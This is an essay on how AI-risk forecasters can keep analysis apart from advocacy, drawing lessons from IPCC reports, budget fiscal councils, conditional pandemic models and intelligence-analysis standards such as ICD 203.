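Withholding a forecast usually leaves readers with the beliefs they already had, while misreporting it gives them a belief the forecaster thinks is false. Ortmann asks whether an economist who expects a bank run should warn the public, since the warning could help cause it. The economist could instead tell only the central bank. A researcher who finds that an AI model can help people make a pathogen could likewise tell the developer and the government before anyone else. This works only if those few people act responsibly, and Kokotajlo's remark about the lack of adults in the room suggests he would not count on that.

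Withholding a forecast can mislead readers if the decision depends on the result. Suppose an institute publishes a risk estimate every January but skips any year in which the estimate is above 20%, to avoid causing panic. Readers who don't know about this policy will see only reassuring figures. Readers who do know will infer from a missing report that the risk is high, which may frighten them more than the number would have. An institute avoids both problems if it chooses which subjects to leave out before it has estimates for them. The Forecasting Research Institute decided to leave engineered pathogens out of its main tournament before it had an estimate, so readers could not infer the size of the risk from the omission.

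Withholding a forecast often achieves little, because other people can make the same prediction, especially if it is a timeline based on public benchmark scores. An employee who has seen a laboratory's unpublished results needs a stronger reason to keep quiet, because nobody outside can supply what she knows. So does a government agency whose job is to warn people.

### What can stay free of values?

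A forecaster can't choose a topic, a wording, a publication date or a threshold for issuing a warning without some view of what matters. If she forecasts extinction instead of job losses, she has judged that extinction deserves the attention. If she asks people for percentages instead of odds, she may get a much higher estimate, and every format has some effect on the answers. Publishing quickly risks mistakes, but waiting gives readers less time to act. It would be careless to ignore the consequences when making these decisions.

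Ortmann discusses a principle proposed by the philosopher Donal Khosrowi, under which a scientist's modelling choices should stay the same even if her view of which outcome is desirable changes. A forecaster who wants a pause in AI development can apply it to her probability by asking whether she would give the same number if she wanted development to speed up. Ortmann objects that deciding to ignore foreseeable effects is itself a value judgment, and can amount to wilful ignorance. This is a good reason not to apply the principle to every decision, but a much weaker reason not to apply it to the probability, because the forecaster can still consider the effects when she decides whether and how to publish it.

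A forecaster may also have to predict how readers will react, since their reaction can change the outcome. She can do this without favouring any particular reaction, and she may still need to do it when her forecast is conditional. In another of Ortmann's examples, an economist correctly says that a bank run will start if 10% of customers withdraw their money. Her statement makes customers nervous, so withdrawals by 5% are now enough to start one. An AI risk forecaster in this position can publish the forecast she held beforehand and explain how she expects publication to change it.

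Forecasters find it hardest to keep their values out when any of several forecasts would prove accurate once published. The newspaper, for example, could correctly print either a 10% or a 90% chance of a bank run. Its editor can still avoid choosing by printing both and explaining that the outcome depends on what depositors expect each other to do.

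## Which rules keep analysis apart from persuasion, and do they work?

Readers usually can't tell whether a forecaster's preferences have influenced her forecast, so governments and research groups have tried rules that don't depend on her integrity. Some limit what analysts may recommend, and others assign the forecasting to people who don't gain from a particular answer. The best evidence that such rules can work comes from government budget forecasts, because economists can measure how wrong they were and in which direction.

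### Inform but don't recommend

When governments set up the IPCC in 1988, they wanted scientists to assess climate change without telling them what to do about it. Under the IPCC's principles, its reports "should be neutral with respect to policy", although they may cover facts relevant to particular policies. For example, its scientists can estimate how much a carbon tax would cut emissions, but they can't tell a country to adopt one.

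Scientists draft the IPCC's reports, and other experts review them twice. Only the final stage departs from scientific independence, according to *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees*. At that stage, government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. In 2014 they removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, because several governments thought the grouping implied who should pay for cuts. The figures remained in the full report, which far fewer people read.

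In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues reviewed comparisons of IPCC projections with later measurements and found that the projections tended to understate climate change, whereas critics often accuse climate scientists of exaggerating. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006. The projections also left out greenhouse gases from thawing permafrost, which holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. The IPCC's first report was an exception, as it predicted more warming than occurred.

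Brysse and colleagues suggest that scientists value restraint, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one. Scientists may also fear attacks from people who already call them alarmists. Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist, called the evidence for this "weak tea" on the blog RealClimate. He thought the errors came mainly from a preference for results that scientists could quantify. A colleague replied that writing by consensus favours what most of the scientists can accept, which tends to exclude plausible extremes. An AI takeover is alarming, hard to quantify and disputed, so any of these tendencies would lead a careful panel to say too little about it.

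The IPCC has also overstated risks. Its 2007 report wrongly warned that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and the panel later adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for correcting errors. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie argue in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (2022) that IPCC reports overemphasise catastrophic scenarios, including one with very high emissions. Both criticisms could be right, because a panel can underestimate how fast ice melts at a given temperature while giving too much space to the hottest scenario.

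Two AI bodies now follow a similar rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a team of more than 30 led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contains no specific policy recommendations. Experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations commented on the draft but, unlike the IPCC's delegates, could not veto it. The senior advisers, who disagree about a good deal, include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned of extinction, Arvind Narayanan, who sees AI as a "normal technology", and Thomas Dietterich, who refused to answer AI Impacts' survey.

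The rule applies only to the report, so its writers can campaign elsewhere. Bengio signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent his views. The writers also had to choose which risks to cover, and in 2026 they focused on those from the most advanced AI and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which the previous edition covered. They had sensible reasons, including the UN's plans to cover broader risks, but a minister who reads only this report will learn much more about some risks than others.

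In their summary, the writers cautiously call it plausible that progress by 2030 will stall, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, without saying how likely each outcome is. Consensus reports also go out of date quickly. In February 2026 the team wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By April the best models were completing three-hour tasks 80% of the time.

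The other body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN panel of 40 scientists. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires it to produce an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel mostly followed this rule in its preliminary report (2026), but it also wrote that a "balanced approach" to governing AI would combine binding laws with voluntary standards, and it called a UN-based forum for governments, developers and scientists "one promising option". Someone who thinks binding AI laws do more harm than good would not call that combination balanced, and a UN panel has some interest in favoring a UN forum.

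António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, launched the report on 1 July 2026. According to the UN's *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), he told governments "Do not wait" before the co-chairs had presented their findings, then left the room out of respect for the panel's independence. As a politician, he may urge governments to act, so the division of roles was formally correct, but journalists heard his call to act before they heard the evidence.

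### Independent forecasters

Finance ministers have an obvious interest in budget forecasts, because a rosy one lets them avoid cutting spending or raising taxes. The economist Jeffrey Frankel compared official forecasts from 33 countries with what happened, in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011). These were the average errors, all on the optimistic side:

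| Forecast made | Budget balance too favourable by | Annual growth too high by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year ahead | 0.2% of GDP | 0.4 percentage points |
| 2 years ahead | 0.8% of GDP | 1.1 percentage points |
| 3 years ahead | 1.5% of GDP | 1.8 percentage points |

The bias was greater in longer-range forecasts, where a minister had less reason to fear being proved wrong soon. It was also worse during booms, which governments assumed would last.

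Eurozone countries were supposed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP, but their forecasts were more biased than other countries' forecasts. Frankel and Jesse Schreger later found that eurozone governments were especially over-optimistic when they were already above the limit, repeatedly predicting rapid improvement that did not come. A limit that encourages governments to control their deficits also gives them a reason to shade their forecasts. AI companies face the same temptation when their safety policies impose burdensome duties once measured danger reaches a set level, as Anthropic's policy does if the pace of progress doubles.

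Chile largely avoided overoptimistic official forecasts. From 2000 the government set a target for its budget balance, but independent experts estimated the economy's long-run growth and the long-run price of copper, the country's main export, so ministers could no longer meet the target by assuming a higher copper price. Frankel found no excess optimism in Chile's official forecasts, even in the boom of 2002 to 2007, when the country ran surpluses.

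About fifty countries now have a fiscal council, an independent body that makes or checks budget forecasts. Frankel and Schreger found less bias in eurozone countries where such a body supplied the forecasts, but governments willing to give up control of their forecasts may have been more honest to begin with.

Independent forecasters still make mistakes. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, created in 2010, predicted for years that productivity growth would recover, but it didn't. The office had no election to win, so this looks like ordinary error. Governments can also ignore or weaken a fiscal council. In 2010 Hungary's government took away its fiscal council's staff after the council criticised the government's budget plans. In September 2022 Liz Truss's government in Britain announced large tax cuts without publishing an official forecast, and the price of government bonds fell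 sharply. Investors had other reasons to sell, but many noticed that the forecast was missing.

AI forecasting has no equivalent of a fiscal council. Sarma and colleagues say forecasting institutions "should be independent of the organizations whose futures they are predicting", and recommend having several, in universities, governments and civil society. Their own review for RAND illustrates how hard independence is to achieve. In it, they ask governments and philanthropists to fund more independent testing of AI, and they list RAND among the organisations that do this testing. They also disclose that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the text, which humans then checked.

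A council for AI would also need information that only the companies have. British law entitles the Office for Budget Responsibility to government data, whereas METR needed Anthropic's permission to publish its evidence, and Anthropic redacted much of it. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei proposed in his November essay placing evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies. These evaluators would learn much more than outsiders do, but they might come to share the companies' views, a long-standing worry about examiners who work inside banks.

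Budget forecasts can be checked against results every year, so Frankel could measure their bias and show which countries had reduced it. An AI council could build a similar record for its forecasts of benchmark scores, spending and the share of AI research done by AI, but never for its forecasts of extinction.

### Forecasts with conditions attached

A conditional forecast lets an analyst inform a decision without predicting what people will decide. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 8% if governments adopt a certain policy and 20% if they don't, and the chance of adoption is 30%. The overall risk is 0.3 × 8% + 0.7 × 20%, or 16.4%. If publishing the forecast raises the chance of adoption to 60%, the overall risk falls to 12.8%, but the 8% and 20% don't change. If a forecaster had published only the 16.4%, her forecast would now be out of date, and her critics could call her an alarmist.

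The two conditional figures no longer hold if publication also changes how dangerous the world is. If the same forecast convinces laboratories that powerful AI is close, and they race for it, the risk might rise to 12% with the policy and 26% without it. Even with a 60% chance of adoption, the overall risk would then be 7.2% + 10.4%, or 17.6%, which is higher than before publication. The forecaster could add racing as another condition, but every yes-or-no condition doubles the number of forecasts she has to make, so five conditions would require 32 forecasts.

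Conditional forecasts can also mislead when governments adopt a policy mainly in worlds that were already dangerous. This is the problem Oscar raised about slowdowns that follow an alarming accident. Imagine 100 equally likely futures, 50 of them dangerous and 50 fairly safe, and a policy that halves the risk in every one:

| | Dangerous futures | Safer futures |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without the policy | 40% | 4% |
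| Risk with the policy | 20% | 2% |
| Chance that governments adopt it | 50% | 10% |

Suppose there are 100 possible futures, 50 dangerous and 50 safer, and a policy that halves the risk in each, from 40% to 20% in the dangerous ones and from 4% to 2% in the safer ones. Governments adopt the policy in 25 of the dangerous futures and 5 of the safer ones. The average risk in those 30 is (25 × 20% + 5 × 2%)/30, or 17%. In the other 70 it is (25 × 40% + 45 × 4%)/70, which is also about 17%. An honest forecaster would report the same risk with the policy as without it, and a reader would conclude that the policy was useless.

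Publishing a forecast can change these figures even if AI becomes no more or less dangerous. If it raises the chance of adoption to 70% in dangerous futures and 50% in safer ones, the average risk with the policy drops from 17% to 12.5%, because a larger share of the futures with the policy are now safer ones. To avoid this, the forecaster can estimate what the risk would be if a lottery decided whether governments adopted the policy, which gives 11% with it and 22% without it. Those are the figures a minister needs, but they depend on a judgment about cause and effect that nobody can score, because only one of the two worlds will exist.

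During the pandemic, many people read conditional forecasts as predictions. In March 2020 the Imperial College modellers projected 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything to slow the virus. Critics later cited this as a failed prediction, although Britain had locked down, so the condition never applied. The modellers themselves had called the condition unlikely, since it assumed people would carry on as normal while the hospitals filled. The figure was useful as a baseline, but it didn't describe an option that any minister had.

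A later set of scenarios can be compared with what happened. In December 2021, scientists advising the British government projected that deaths in England would peak at between 600 and 6,000 a day if ministers added no further restrictions against the Omicron variant. Ministers added none, and deaths peaked below 300 a day. Omicron was milder than several of the models had assumed, and many people chose to stay at home. When a journalist asked about the lack of more hopeful scenarios, Graham Medley, who chaired the modelling group, replied that modellers generally model what officials ask them to. Whoever chooses the conditions can therefore influence what the public hears, even if the modellers have no preference.

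The AI Futures Project has applied the method to a real decision by an AI company. The day after Anthropic announced its delay of at least six weeks, Lifland published the group's estimate of the effect. The model's median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would be delayed by only two to three days, or 5–7% of the six weeks, because Anthropic's research would continue during the delay. The group thought this estimate was slightly too low.

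Amodei had also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The group estimated that continuing this throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. It estimated that the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggested as a legal requirement would cause delays of about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. A waiting period has a larger effect than one postponed training run because it applies to every new model.

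These estimates help readers compare policies even if they don't share the group's wish for a pause. A reader might still suspect bias, because the same post calls for a pause and "two to three days" makes Anthropic's step look inadequate. But the group also warned that its figure was too low and called the 14-day wait "non-negligible". An advocate looking for the most damning number would probably have done neither. A more serious limitation is that the estimate counts only days, so it leaves out any benefit if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its model safer or harder to steal.

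A forecaster who gives only conditional forecasts doesn't tell readers how likely the conditions are, which they need to know. IPCC scientists estimate the warming under each emissions scenario but not the likelihood of the scenarios, so policymakers "are left to use their own judgment", as *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* points out. Yet most of the IPCC scientists who answered that paper's survey thought the world would miss the targets of the Paris climate agreement. An AI forecaster can avoid this omission by publishing the risk with a policy, the risk without it and her estimate of the chance that governments adopt it. If her overall figure later changes, readers can see whether she has revised her estimates of the risk or of the policy's chances.

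Sarma and colleagues suggest that officials also decide in advance what evidence would make them reassess their plans. Their examples are AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Officials would then depend less on predicted dates, but the people who measure whether AI has reached those thresholds would face the same pressure as Europe's finance ministries.

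### Standards for intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies have long worried about analysts who tell leaders what they want to hear. Sherman Kent, a historian who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967, thought analysts should work close enough to policymakers to know their needs, but not so close that the analysts lost their objectivity. Analysts would estimate what the Soviet Union might do, and officials would choose the response.

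Kent also wanted analysts to say how likely things were. In 1951 his colleagues wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When he asked them what odds they meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. At a conference in June 2026, Philip Tetlock made the same complaint about the phrase "a distinct possibility", as the Harvard Kennedy School (2026) reports. He said prominent forecasters have little reason to give numbers, because they risk losing status if they are wrong. A vague phrase also helps an advocate, who can let an alarmed reader assume 80% and later tell a critic that she meant 20%.

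American intelligence agencies turned advice about keeping analysis apart from persuasion into formal rules after they wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2007, bars analysts from shaping an assessment to promote a policy. They must describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternative explanations and explain why a judgment has changed. The 2015 version also assigns probability ranges to terms, so that "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%.

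Several of these duties would suit AI forecasters. Lifland hesitated to put a prominent disclaimer on his timeline model because he feared readers would dismiss it. The directive would have required an analyst to state the uncertainty however readers might react.

Nobody has shown that the directive reduced political bias, and it is hard to check even whether analysts follow it. In an experiment by Marcoci and colleagues (2019), 15 raters used the directive's criteria to grade 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. The raters often disagreed despite training, and the researchers recommended using at least three for each report. Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them very accurate, but the analysts expressed more doubt than their record justified, much as Brysse and colleagues believe climate scientists do.

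Good procedures don't guarantee a correct answer. In September 1962 Kent's own office judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, a few weeks before American aircraft photographed them there. Analysts also can't control what politicians do with an estimate, as had already happened with the missile gap.

The rules also depend on leaders tolerating unwelcome findings. In spring 2025 the US National Intelligence Council concluded that Venezuela's government was probably not directing a criminal gang, which undercut President Trump's legal argument for deporting alleged members. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, dismissed the council's acting chair and his deputy. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence. Critics accused her of politicising it, so both sides appealed to the same standard of neutrality.

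Kent's separation is harder to achieve in an AI company. Amodei forecasts what AI will do, decides when Anthropic trains its next model and tells Congress what laws to pass. Even an analyst elsewhere in the company would work for people whose shares may lose value if her report is alarming. Ortutay reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

### Advocating in the open

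Roger Pielke, the political scientist who co-wrote the complaint about catastrophic climate scenarios, thinks experts can be advocates. In *The Honest Broker* (2007) he describes several roles they can choose. An "issue advocate" argues for one policy. An "honest broker" sets out the available policies and their likely consequences so that others can choose. Pielke's main objection is to the "stealth issue advocate", who promotes a policy while claiming only to report the science.

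A forecaster who writes that a 10% risk of catastrophe "means we must pause" is a stealth issue advocate if she presents the pause as a scientific result. She could become an open advocate by stating how she weighed the risk against the downsides of a pause. As an honest broker, she would estimate the risk under a pause, a waiting period and no new rules, without recommending any of them. Lifland's comparison of the two delays was close to honest brokering, although he went on to argue for a pause.

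Pielke thinks committees make better honest brokers than individuals do, because one person rarely understands or takes seriously every option. From 1972, the US Congress had such a body, the Office of Technology Assessment, which set out policy options without choosing among them. Its neutrality did not protect it from politicians looking for something to cut, and Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

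Experts may lose less trust by advocating openly than they fear. Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 Americans a statement by a fictional climate scientist. Most kinds of advocacy, including a general call for action on climate change, had little effect on his credibility, but it fell when he recommended building more nuclear power stations. A single statement from a stranger is a weak test, and an official may lose more trust in a forecaster who keeps asking for the same law.

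Disclosing a conflict of interest protects readers less than they might expect. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. Their average suggestion was about $20 when their interest stayed secret and about $24 when they had to disclose it, perhaps because the warning made exaggeration seem fairer. The guessers didn't discount the advice enough, so their average guess rose from about $17 to $18 with disclosure. Disclosure helps most when readers can also check the advice, for example by rerunning a forecaster's model with their own assumptions.

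The UN General Assembly requires members of its AI panel to disclose financial, professional and personal interests before their appointment and throughout their term. Its resolution requires donations to the panel to be made public, but doesn't require the same for members' interests. Readers may therefore be unable to find out about a member's shares or consulting work and allow for them.

Advocates can also keep forecasts and recommendations in separate documents, as the AI Futures Project did when it labelled *AI 2040* a recommendation. The press doesn't always preserve that distinction. Axios' *First look* (2026) presented the plan as a new essay from the group whose first essay JD Vance had read, so the forecast's fame helped promote the recommendation. A stricter rule would assign forecasting and policy to separate teams and have the forecasters finalize their numbers before the policy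 staff see them. That is realistic for RAND but much harder for a group of half a dozen people.

Forecasters can also influence readers by choosing when to update, which fixed publication dates would address. In spring 2026 the AI Futures Project said it tentatively planned quarterly updates, but the timetable slipped, and it called the next two "Q2.5" and "Q3.5". A strict timetable would have prevented the group from publishing alarming news within days while waiting months to publish a reassuring correction. But it might also have delayed the response to METR's report on Anthropic until the new year.

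A forecaster could allow for emergencies with a rule that treats good and bad news alike. She might promise to publish within a week whenever her median date moves by more than a year in either direction, and otherwise to wait for the next scheduled update. Each update would list the old forecast, the new one, the reason for the change and any change in definitions. Readers could then check whether her revisions keep moving in the same direction.

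Publishing revisions also gives critics material. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics releases job figures on dates it announces in advance and routinely revises them as more employers reply. On 1 August 2025, it lowered its figures for May and June by a total of 258,000 jobs. President Trump called the numbers rigged and fired the bureau's commissioner the same day. The *AI 2027* team faced milder criticism when it moved its forecast dates back, although a team that never moved its dates would deserve less trust.
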